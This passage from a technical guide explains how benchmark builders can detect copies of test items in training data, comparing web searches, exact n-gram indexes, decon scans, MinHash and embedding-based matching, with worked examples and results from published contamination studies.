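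Much of the problem lay in the search service. Google's search API returns only some of the results shown on its public website. With those results, even a perfect judge would have matched the human verdicts on only 80% of the questions. The language model added little accuracy. A simple rule that flagged a question whenever Google returned any result scored 73%, slightly better than GPT-5. GPT-5 with Brave's search service scored 54%, no better than flagging every question. The human verdicts are also imperfect, and a second person who repeated 50 of the searches agreed with the first on 84% of them.

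Balepur and colleagues then ran the check on 12 published benchmarks. It found 47% of the sampled questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, 45% of those from MMLU, and none from HellaSwag. The check has low recall, so the true shares for some of these benchmarks are probably higher.

These figures come from benchmarks that had been public for years, so they include copies made both before and after release. TruthfulQA's questions were written for the benchmark, so many of the copies probably come from it. Questions from student exams are more relevant to screening. The human searchers found many of these on flashcard and tutoring sites, where they may have appeared before anyone put them in a benchmark. Anyone building a benchmark from exam papers should expect a web search to find many of the questions.

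#### Why "online" does not mean "in the training data"

Moore and Diana (2026) caution in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, a review of tools for checking test questions, that finding a question online does not show that a particular model trained on it. A crawler has to copy the page while the question is there, and the developer has to use that crawl and keep the page after filtering. A page posted after the training cutoff cannot have affected the model, although it may affect the next one. A model may also have trained on a page that has since disappeared from the web, if an old crawl preserved it.

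The scores in *BenchMarker* fit this caution. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that the check found online and 75% on the rest. On TruthfulQA they did slightly worse on the online questions, scoring 76% against 78% on the rest. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on the questions, because the online ones may be easier or harder. Removing the online questions from all 12 benchmarks left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

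Researchers can check whether Common Crawl visited a page containing benchmark items without searching the full crawl. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* describes using Bing to find pages that contained benchmark items word for word, then looking up their addresses in Common Crawl's records. The researchers found a full search impractical because Common Crawl was adding about 20 terabytes a month, but the address records needed only 2.5 terabytes. They also limited the search to the years from which each model's data came. A match in both stages shows that Common Crawl visited the page, though the model's developer may still have filtered it out.

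A benchmark builder who finds a question online can replace it without knowing whether any model has trained on it. That uncertainty matters more when the builder reports the screening results, because a web search cannot show what any particular model was trained on.

Balepur and colleagues also searched six open corpora for exact matches, and the results agreed with the human searchers' findings for only 52% to 56% of the questions. This is weak evidence against corpus searches, because the human searchers were checking the web, and a question can be there without being in a given corpus. The corpus results also look wrong. The published scores imply that the search flagged about 219 of the 229 questions as being in the Pile, whereas Xu and colleagues found no benchmark with more than 13.2% of its items dirty in that corpus. The two studies used different questions and matching rules, but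 a gap this large suggests a fault in the queries.

### What a search with no matches means

*QUENCH* (Khan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) searched four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) for the exact text of each of its 400 English quiz questions, most of them transcribed from YouTube videos. It found no matches, reported "zero contamination" and concluded that any model's performance on the benchmark is unrelated to memorization. The search cannot support that conclusion, although it was a sensible step that many benchmark builders skip.

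The questions average 83 words, and an exact search for a whole question misses any copy that differs by one word or comma. Khan and colleagues extracted the text from video images and corrected it by hand, so another person's transcript of the same quiz would probably differ somewhere. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that tolerates changes in wording, lists 36 benchmark items that only the tolerant search flagged as contaminated.

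The corpora were also not the models' own training data. Khan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose training data is secret. GPT-4 Turbo has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, while the Pile stops in 2020. If a fan had posted the quiz questions in 2022, GPT-4 Turbo could have trained on them, but a search of the Pile would not have found them.

Khan and colleagues tried to check the sources as well as the questions. They measured how much text six open datasets contained from YouTube and from a quiz blog that supplied about 7% of the questions. They called the amounts negligible because they were tiny shares of each dataset, but a tiny share of a huge corpus can still hold an entire benchmark. OSCAR, one of the six, contained about 23,000 tokens from the blog, enough for roughly 200 questions of average length. It was not among the four corpora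 they searched for the questions themselves.

Finally, a quiz about history, films and geography tests remembered facts, so good performance must partly reflect memory even if no model has seen the questions. The search supports the narrower claim that none of the questions appeared verbatim in the four corpora.

### Searching only part of a corpus

Builders who cannot search a whole corpus may search a random sample. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) mentions an earlier study of harmful web content that covered only 1% of Common Crawl's files, about 81 gigabytes, because of hardware limits. A sample that small can be adequate for estimating how common something is, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular benchmark item is in the corpus.

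Suppose that a corpus contains k copies of an item and the builder searches a random fraction f of it. Each copy has a probability of 1 − f of being outside the sample. If the copies are independent, the probability of missing all of them is

(1 − f)^k

The table gives the chance that searching a sample of a corpus misses every copy, assuming that the search recognizes any copy in the sample. With ten copies, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%, for a 1% sample, and 0.7^10, or about 3%, for a 30% sample.

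| Copies in the corpus | 1% searched | 10% searched | 30% searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

A small sample can miss even very common items. If a corpus contained all 99 GitHub copies of a typical HumanEval prompt, a 1% sample would miss all of them 37% of the time.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much of the corpus to search. To keep the chance of missing an item at 5%, a builder has to search about 26% of the corpus if it contains ten copies of the item, and 95% if it contains only one. Small samples are therefore least reliable for items with only a few copies, which can still noticeably raise scores on multiple-choice questions.

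A sample can still reveal that a benchmark has a problem. If a draft has 500 items, each with ten copies in the corpus, a 1% sample would find about 48 of the items, which should be enough to make the builder distrust the source they came from. Removing only those 48 would leave about 452 contaminated items in the benchmark. When a sample produces several matches, the builder should search the full corpus or stop using that source.

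Real copies are rarely independent. Ten copies may be on mirrors of the same website, and a crawler may store them in the same file. If the builder samples whole files, those ten copies are found or missed together. The chance of missing them all with a 1% sample is then 99%, rather than the 90% it would be for independent copies. Sampling individual documents from across the corpus reduces this problem. Spiesberger and colleagues sampled Olmo 3's pretraining data in a way that kept its parts in proportion, which protects against leaving out a small but important part by chance.

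The calculation applies only to the corpus the sample came from. An open corpus is not a random sample of a developer's secret corpus, so searching all of DCLM-baseline does not make f equal to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra or any other closed model.

### Keeping the search itself from leaking items

Screening a benchmark before release can leak its questions and answers into training data. The web check by Balepur and colleagues sends each question and its correct answer to a search service and then to a language model. This is harmless if the benchmark is already public, but if it is unpublished, two outside companies receive a complete copy of every item, which they may store and, depending on their terms, use for training.

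The safest option is a **local index**. The builder downloads an open corpus or a published index and runs every search on a private machine, so no item text reaches an outside server. This works for open corpora, post-training datasets and older benchmarks, but not for the live web. Hosted corpus-search tools carry an intermediate risk. A university server may be less likely than a commercial service to feed queries into a model, but it can still log them. Xu and colleagues let people upload whole benchmarks for contamination monitoring. Their service suits published benchmarks better than drafts.

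To avoid revealing a full benchmark item to a web search service, builders can send **partial queries**. A distinctive phrase of eight to ten words is often enough to find a copy, and the query should leave out the answer. Suppose a question asks which of four enzymes a particular mutation disables in a patient with three listed symptoms. The builder could search for the unusual combination of symptoms, then compare the results with the full question by hand or with a model running locally. Short phrases bring up more irrelevant pages, which take time to read. If the builder sends many different fragments of the same item, the service could piece them together from its logs.

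Searching for a question's source document reveals even less about the question. A benchmark builder can check whether a medical case report is online by searching for its title, without showing what the question asks about it. Looking up a page's URL in Common Crawl's index doesn't expose the question either.

Some checks require sending the full item to a provider, such as testing whether a closed model already knows the answer. Before sending anything, the builder should get terms on data retention that specify whether the provider stores the queries, for how long, who can read them, and whether it may train on them. Terms for business customers often differ from those for free accounts, and a search company and the model company behind it may have separate policies. Builders usually cannot verify that a provider keeps its promises, so even good terms are weaker protection than a local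 search.

Running the local searches first reduces leaks, because the builder can drop or rewrite matching items before any web search, and fewer drafts then need outside queries. Held-out items need the most protection because their value depends on staying private for years. For these, a builder may reasonably accept a less thorough web search to avoid ever sending the full text to anyone.

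## Searching for exact and nearly exact copies

The simplest method is to search the corpus for an item's own words. A program can index the corpus once and then look up pieces of each item, or it can index the items and scan the whole corpus for matches.

| | Index the corpus | Index the items |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually does it | Benchmark builders | Model developers |
| Work for a rewritten item | Seconds to minutes | Another pass over the corpus |
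| Work for a new corpus | Days of indexing | One pass |
| Storage | About half the size of the corpus, or much more | A table that fits in memory |
| Result | A list of items that have copies | A list of documents that contain items |

Benchmark builders usually want the first direction because their drafts keep changing while the corpus stays the same. Model developers are in the opposite situation, since they keep adding data while the list of published benchmarks grows slowly by comparison.

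The steps are much the same either way:

1. Normalize the text, for example by removing capitals and punctuation, so that trivial differences do not hide a copy.
2. Cut the text into n-grams.
3. Look up the n-grams of one side in the index of the other.
4. Turn the hits into a score.
5. Compare the score with a threshold.

Normalization works only if the benchmark and the corpus are normalized in the same way. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training corpus, describes a thorough procedure. Its developers converted equivalent Unicode characters to a single form, lowercased everything, and dropped common words such as "the" before cutting the text into 13-grams. A developer can apply these steps to the corpus during the scan, but a benchmark builder who queries a finished index can't change the stored text and can only try several versions of each query, as the *Hubble* team did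 for some of its test items.

### Indexing the corpus

Xu and colleagues' search engine, infini-gram mini, uses an FM-index, which biologists also use to search DNA. An FM-index is a compressed form of a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the order is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. Entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so a program can count the phrase's occurrences without reading the whole text. Here, two entries, *ana* and *anana*, begin with "ana", so it occurs twice.

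A full suffix array is about six times the size of the corpus. The FM-index keeps only every 32nd entry of the array and every 64th entry of the reverse table, which gives each position's place in the sorted order. It also keeps a compressed string of the characters that come just before each entry. This string is enough for counting, because the program can work through the query backwards. To count "ana" in "banana", it starts with the three entries that begin with "a" and finds that "n" comes before two of them. It then finds that "a" comes before both of the resulting entries, "na" and "nana", and returns a count of two. The program can also rebuild any passage from the index, so it needs no separate copy of the corpus.

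The resulting index is 0.44 times the size of the corpus. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that 75 such machines would need 19 hours. However, searches are slower. Counting a 50-character string in DCLM-baseline takes 1.7 seconds on average, so checking a draft of 500 items with 38 pieces each would take about nine hours if the queries ran one at a time, which is still short enough to run overnight.

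Xu and colleagues labeled each item by its overlap score, the share of its 50-character pieces found in the corpus. Items scoring below 20% were labeled clean, those from 20% up to 80% suspicious, and those at 80% or above dirty. The thresholds come from Meta's report on its Llama 2 models. Xu and colleagues searched only for the question, because an answer may be a single number or letter. For reading-comprehension benchmarks, they searched for the passage instead.

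### How a few changed words hide a copy

The search is exact and case-sensitive, so one different character breaks every piece that contains it. Suppose an item has 46 words of five letters each, or 275 characters with the spaces. A 50-character piece can start at any of the first 38 words, so a verbatim copy scores 38 out of 38. Each piece covers eight words and the first two letters of a ninth, so changing one word breaks about nine pieces.

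The table shows what happens if someone changes the 9th word, then also the 18th, the 27th and the 36th.

| Words changed | Pieces found | Overlap score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 of 38 | 100% | Dirty |
| 1 | 29 of 38 | 76% | Suspicious |
| 2 | 20 of 38 | 53% | Suspicious |
| 3 | 11 of 38 | 29% | Suspicious |
| 4 | 2 of 38 | 5% | Clean |

Changing one word is enough to take the item out of the dirty group, and changing four well-spaced words makes it pass as clean. Any reader would still recognize the copy, because 42 of the 46 words are the same. The spacing matters because four changes in a row, from the 18th word to the 21st, would break only 12 pieces and leave a score of 68%.

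Accidental changes, such as a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one or a line break in place of a space, have the same effect. Builders should therefore read the suspicious matches as well as the dirty ones.

### What the search found in 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues found a noticeable share of dirty items in 12 of the 24 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for some of them. For the larger benchmarks, the percentage is based on a sample of 1,000 items.

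| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | Next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
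| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most rates are higher in DCLM-baseline than in the Pile, but only partly because DCLM-baseline is newer. It is also about 13 times as large. The 2025 snapshots are newer than both but often have lower rates, as with ARC-Challenge.

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a dirty item means that the passage was online, but the questions may not have been. The jump from 2.7% to 33.0% between two successive crawls probably has more to do with which copies of Wikipedia the crawler visited than with the benchmark.

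What a zero means also depends on when the benchmark came out. GPQA came out in 2023, after both older corpora end, so those corpora could not contain copies of the finished benchmark. They could still contain pages its writers had copied from, but the search found none. The same is true of Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in 2025. Searching the older corpora for these two benchmarks therefore amounts to screening them before release, and both pass, at least for exact copies.

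Reporting only the dirty rates would leave out the suspicious items in HellaSwag and LiveCodeBench. HellaSwag has no dirty items in any of the corpora, but 341 of its 1,000 sampled items are suspicious in DCLM-baseline. Its makers took many of its text openings from how-to articles on the web, which may explain the partial matches. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, also has no dirty items, but 188 of its 880 problems are suspicious in the January 2025 crawl.

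The detailed counts do not always match the headline rates. For GSM8K in the January 2025 crawl, the paper gives a rate of 5.5% in one place and 76 dirty questions out of 1,000 (7.6%) in another. The difference is too small to change the overall findings, but it matters for tracking a single benchmark over time.

#### How often the answer is there too

For each dirty item, Xu and colleagues retrieved the text around the item's rarest piece and asked GPT-4o mini what it contained.

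| What the corpus contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, and answer in the benchmark's format | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, and answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The answer was present in some form for 64% to 85% of the dirty items. The figure for 2025 is lower partly because of the copies of GSM8K with deliberately wrong solutions.

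These shares could be too low or too high. The model was given only about 400 characters on each side of the match, so it would miss an answer key at the bottom of a long page. But SQuAD's answers are phrases from the passage, so any copy of the passage contains them. SQuAD supplies nearly a quarter of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, which probably inflates the share there.

### Indexing the items and scanning the corpus

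Ai2, the nonprofit research institute behind the Olmo models, wrote an open tool called decon for the second direction. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, explains how it works:

1. decon splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage. It cuts these into short n-grams, five tokens long by default, and builds a table that lists the items containing each n-gram.
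2. It reads each training document and looks up n-grams at regular intervals. Almost all of these lookups find nothing, which is why the scan is fast.
3. After a hit, it moves left and right from that point, checking every n-gram and keeping track of which items still match. It gives up on an item after 11 misses, so one changed word does not end the match.
4. It calculates how much of the question it has found, giving more weight to rare n-grams.
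5. It adds the evidence from the answer and the passage, and flags the document if the total reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default.

The weighted overlap in step 4 is

O = (total weight of the question's n-grams found) / (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

The weight is the inverse document frequency, which is lower for n-grams that occur in many items. Suppose a question has six common n-grams with a weight of 1 and four rare ones with a weight of 4, for a total weight of 22. A page that contains only the six common ones scores 6/22, or 27%. Without weights, it would score 60%.

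In step 5, the question normally counts for 75% of the score and the answer for 25%. If there is also a passage, the question counts for 70%, the answer for 20% and the passage for 10%. When the question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, decon moves some of the question's weight to the other parts, because a match with a short question is weaker evidence.

decon is also meant to demand a closer match from short questions. Judging by the names of its settings, a question of up to 20 tokens needs a perfect match, and the requirement eases to 80% at 50 tokens. The formula printed in the report does the opposite, since it multiplies the overlap of *long* questions by 0.8. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should follow the code.

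#### Bugs that look like clean results

The first version of decon missed copies of SQuAD because of a preprocessing error. It also handled DROP badly, because the questions are short and refer to a long passage. Splitting the items into parts fixed this. Errors like these are dangerous because they produce a reassuringly low match count. A builder can guard against them by planting a few draft items in a test file, some exact and some lightly edited, and checking that the search finds them.

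Much of the benchmark content that decon found in Olmo 3's data was obvious. Existing training collections such as Flan contained complete validation or test sets, with the benchmark's text pasted into templates. Removing the matches lowered scores on some benchmarks, including DROP and SQuAD. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after the developers removed the copies. They cite another team's explanation, that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

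#### Speed and what the counts mean

*Contamination Detection*, the documentation for a Python version of decon, reports a scan of 30 gigabytes of web text. The tool built its index in 39 seconds, then scanned about 5.2 million documents in 176 seconds and flagged 1,851 of them. At that speed, scanning all 16.7 terabytes of DCLM-baseline would take about 27 hours, compared with 12.6 days to build an FM-index of it. The comparison is rough because the machines may differ, but a benchmark builder who needs to search an unindexed corpus only once could well finish sooner by scanning. After about ten rounds of rewriting the benchmark and rescanning, building the FM-index would have been faster.

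Scans count contaminated documents, but benchmark builders need to know how many items are contaminated, and a tiny share of documents can contain many items. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a way to prepare web text for training, reports a decon scan of about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks. The scan flagged only 243 documents, but these contained 517 matches with benchmark items. For MMLU alone, 117 documents accounted for 322 matches, since a single page of exam questions can contain many items.

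### How the matching rule changes the result

Developers have used very different rules for flagging matches. For GPT-3, one shared n-gram of 8 to 13 words was enough to flag an item. For GPT-4, OpenAI checked three random 50-character strings from each item. Google's PaLM team required 70% of an item's n-grams to occur in the corpus. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of scoring a match on 13 benchmarks and seven models with searchable training data.

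An invented example shows the differences. An item has 40 tokens, and the search uses 8-grams, of which the item has 33. In one corpus, a single document shares a run of 16 tokens with the item. In another, two unrelated documents each share eight tokens with it.

| Scoring rule | One run of 16 tokens | Two separate runs of 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens inside any match | 16 of 40 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
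| Share of 8-grams found | 9 of 33 (27%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| Longest run only | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The first rule gives the same result in both cases, although the second is more likely to be a coincidence. The fourth method in the study is a variant of the first that allows a few substituted tokens.

Singh and colleagues judged the rules by their estimated performance gain, which is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that a rule marks as clean. If a model gets 70% overall and 60% on the clean items, the estimated gain is 10 points. They assume that a better rule picks out the items that actually helped the model, and so produces a larger gain.

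By this measure, counting only the longest run worked best overall. It detected a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, while each of the other rules detected gains in 33 to 37 combinations. It was also the only rule that detected any gains for GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (a set of basic programming problems). The other rules usually did better on HellaSwag and PIQA.

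With 8-grams, 67.9% of PIQA's items had at least one match in the training data of the largest Llama model, but with 10-grams only 33.8% did. The extra items matched with 8-grams seemed to have helped the model, so the longer n-grams were missing real contamination. Ignoring n-grams that occur only once in the corpus had a similar effect, but allowing up to five substituted tokens left the ranking of items almost unchanged.

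The best thresholds were low and differed between benchmarks. For the longest-run rule, they were 8% to 12% of an item's tokens on MMLU and 18% to 22% on MATH. These thresholds are not directly comparable with the 80% that Xu and colleagues use, because the longest run is a stricter measure than counting all matching pieces found anywhere. Still, they suggest that overlaps much shorter than a full copy can matter.

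These results are correlational, and the flagged items may simply be easier, as OpenAI suspected for PIQA. Singh and colleagues also picked the threshold that gave the strongest result for each model and benchmark, which tends to exaggerate the gains. The method requires a model that has been tested on the benchmark and a searchable copy of that model's training data, so a benchmark builder could apply it to a draft only with an open model.

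#### The edited copy under different rules

The rules also disagree about the 46-word item with four changed words. The table treats each word as one token and ignores decon's weights.

| Rule | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of 50-character pieces | 2 of 38 (5%) | No |
| Any shared run of 13 words | Longest run is 10 words | No |
| At least 80% of 5-word runs, roughly as in decon | At most 22 of 42 (52%) | No |
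| Longest run of at least 10% of the item | 10 of 46 (22%) | Yes |
| Any shared run of 8 words | Four runs of 8 and one of 10 | Yes |

Many developers still use the 13-gram rule. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to work in a computer terminal, reports that its training tasks share no run of 13 tokens with either of two benchmarks. That result rules out long verbatim passages in the task descriptions, but not copies with a change every dozen words. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes n-gram matching as the dominant approach and says there is no theoretically optimal way to balance missed copies against false alarms.

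*QCBench* (2025), which presents 350 quantitative chemistry questions, shows how much the threshold alone can change the result. A search using 4-grams flagged 191 questions (54.6%) at a threshold of 0.5 but only one at 0.8. The results of a second method, which tolerates small differences, varied less with the threshold, from 26 questions flagged at 0.5 to 13 at 0.9. A contamination rate therefore means little unless the benchmark's builders also report the n-gram length, the scoring rule and the threshold.

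### False positives from short questions and boilerplate

Lenient rules catch more edited copies but also produce more false alarms, partly because some questions are short. Xu and colleagues give the example of "Where do you buy vegetables?", a question from a common-sense benchmark that matched a line in an unrelated dialogue. A question this short is in effect a single piece, so it can only score 0% or 100%.

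If a short question appears verbatim and its answer follows, the builder should treat the match as real even if the page's author never saw the benchmark, because the model could still have learned the answer from that page. Searching for the question together with its answer or its options is a good way to separate these matches from pages that contain only the question.

Boilerplate is the other main cause of meaningless matches. Multiple-choice tests reuse the same option lists, so hundreds of unrelated questions can share a string like "a true true b false false c false true d false true", an example from Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Math word problems also share stock phrases, and Singh and colleagues give "a mosaic with chips of" as an example.

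Some matches are hard to judge. One GSM8K question asks how many wheels are left over after Henry assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest match in the training data contained "cars and 73 motorcycles". Singh and colleagues think this is probably a true match, partly because the two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. That is weak evidence, since larger models solve more problems in general and the shared phrase contains no information about the answer.

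Developers have several ways to reduce false alarms:

- **Ignoring common phrases.** Microsoft's team made a list of frequent 13-grams and tried not to count them as matches. The *MixtureVitae* developers filtered out exam instructions and formatting. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes removing templates that recur throughout a dataset.
- **Requiring a minimum length.** The developers of a theorem-proving model, in *daVinci-Prover* (2026), automatically confirmed a token-level match between formal theorem statements only if the statement had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. For problems in ordinary language, they required an exact match of the whole problem, with at least 12 content words or symbols.
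- **Reading the uncertain cases.** The same team set approximate matches aside for manual review.

The first two methods can miss real copies. A 10-word question is too short for a 20-token minimum, and a filter for exam instructions may remove most of a short item's text.

Developers accept this because they search billions of documents and cannot read every match. But if a lenient search flags 100 of a builder's 500 draft items, one person can read the matching passages in a day or two. It therefore makes sense for builders to start with 8-grams and a low threshold, sort the matches by their longest shared run, and reject the false alarms by hand.

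### Searches that tolerate small changes

Some tools look for near-copies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common method for removing duplicates. The developers turned each training sample into a set of 7-character n-grams and compared the sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of n-grams two sets share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both. Because the n-grams are short, changing a word affects only a few of them, so a copy with a few changed words still scores high.

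Comparing every pair of samples would take too long, so the developers used MinHash to condense each sample into a short signature. They then compared in full only the pairs whose signatures suggested a match. Because the signatures are approximate, the search can miss some pairs that are similar enough to count.

This method suits comparisons between texts of similar length, such as a draft item and an exercise in a post-training dataset. It works badly for finding an item inside a long web page. The 275-character item has at most 269 different 7-character n-grams, and a page of 10,000 characters can have nearly 10,000. Even if such a page quotes the item in full, the similarity is only about 3%.

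Any score that divides by the length of the document can miss a test question quoted in a long document. *Infini-gram* (2024), which covers an earlier version of the search engine, describes a filter that discards a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occur in the evaluation data. This filter catches copies of whole documents but would keep a long blog post that quotes one test question. Benchmark builders should check that the score divides by the length of the benchmark item instead.

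*SoftMatcha 2* searches a large corpus for short phrases and allows substituted, inserted and deleted words. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists words close to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each of them with words close to "gold", keeps only the phrases that occur, and does the same for "medal". Discarding phrases at every step keeps the number of combinations from growing too large. The penalty for leaving out or adding a word is small for a word like "the" and larger for a rare word.

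In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these searches took less than 0.28 seconds, but the index for that corpus takes up 21.6 terabytes. The tool is designed for queries of about ten words, so a builder would search for several distinctive phrases from each item. In the edited 46-word item, a ten-word phrase contains only one or two of the changed words, so this search could find the copy if the replacements are close in meaning. It would still miss a version that rewords the whole question, which requires a search that compares the meaning of longer texts.

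## Searching for paraphrases and source material

To compare the meanings of whole questions and passages, programs use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of vector a. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

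Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, combined this ranking with a language model that judges the closest matches. Spiesberger and colleagues later used the same design on much more text and added a check by hand. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the corpus into passages, and embed every passage and every item.
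2. For each item, rank the passages by cosine similarity and keep the closest.
3. Ask a language model whether each of these candidates really duplicates the item.
4. Have a person label a sample of the pairs, to measure how often the model is wrong.

### Why a similarity threshold is not enough

Skipping the judge and flagging everything above a fixed similarity would take less computation, but it could also flag texts that only share a topic, because their vectors are similar too. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an embedding search could not reliably distinguish a reworded MMLU history question from other questions about US history. A search can also miss translations, because only embedding models trained on several languages place a translated question near the original.

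Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often pairs of benchmark items and training passages were real duplicates at different levels of embedding similarity, using 128,408 pairs. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore accept many false matches and miss every duplicate with a lower score. These results apply to one embedding model and to programming problems, so a builder with a different model or subject has to repeat the measurement.

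Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter version in *IronLLM*, a report on a small language model for robots and cars. They passed only pairs scoring above 0.8 to a judge and then to a person. If their embedding model behaves at all like the one above, this saved a lot of reading but discarded many real duplicates unseen.

The judge also makes mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, had the stronger Gemini 3 Pro recheck the pairs it accepted, and labeled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini 3 Flash identified at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It missed a larger share of the pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test problem: 30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category.

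A builder should label some rejected pairs as well as accepted ones, since any duplicates the judge missed are among the rejected pairs. Suppose the judge rejects 2,000 pairs for a draft benchmark. If a person reads 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds two real duplicates, the judge has probably missed about 40 in total.

A builder can keep drafts private by running the judge locally. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models on their judge's labels. The one for CodeForces found 84% of the duplicates in a validation set, and 97% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates according to those labels. However, duplicates made up a quarter of that set. If they made up only 1% of candidates, about half of the model's flags would be wrong at the same error rates.

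### What the search found in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and the three post-training datasets for passages close to each MBPP and CodeForces problem. For each problem, they kept the closest 0.1% of passages in each dataset. The judge then assessed 100 of these, either the closest 100 or a random selection.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its top matches, as did 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. Only 28% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so searching past the first result found duplicates for many more of them. Easier contest problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

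The 100% figure for MBPP could be slightly inflated. The first judge accepted about 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs in the hand-labeled sample. If such errors were independent, 100 unrelated passages would produce at least one false match more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). The recheck should have removed many of these false matches, and false matches cannot explain why about 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their closest match. The 75.9% figure for CodeForces is more likely to be too low, because the judge missed some matches and the pretraining sample was small.

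These figures depend heavily on a broad definition. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whoever wrote it. They sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by form:

| Form of the duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
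| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that covers the item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest group contains texts that few people would call copies. In one MBPP problem, the task is to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. In its "duplicate", the task is to find the largest sum of any run of neighboring numbers in a list. The same well-known algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. Another MBPP problem, on the volume of a sphere, matched a one-line function in a different programming language.

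This also explains why text filters miss most of these pairs. Together, all the decontamination methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

The same search found the exact copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), reports copies of 70% of the test set, but the current version reports a share that high only for puzzles on grids of 4 × 4 or larger. Olmo 3's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training stage. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies, though reinforcement learning might have raised the score without them.

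### How duplicates change scores on seen and unseen items

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They used language models to write the semantic duplicates. For MuSR, they used murder mysteries built from a tree of facts, and either regenerated the story from the same tree or changed branches that did not affect the solution. For each benchmark, they also tested the model on a related one: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

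| Benchmark | Extra training data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
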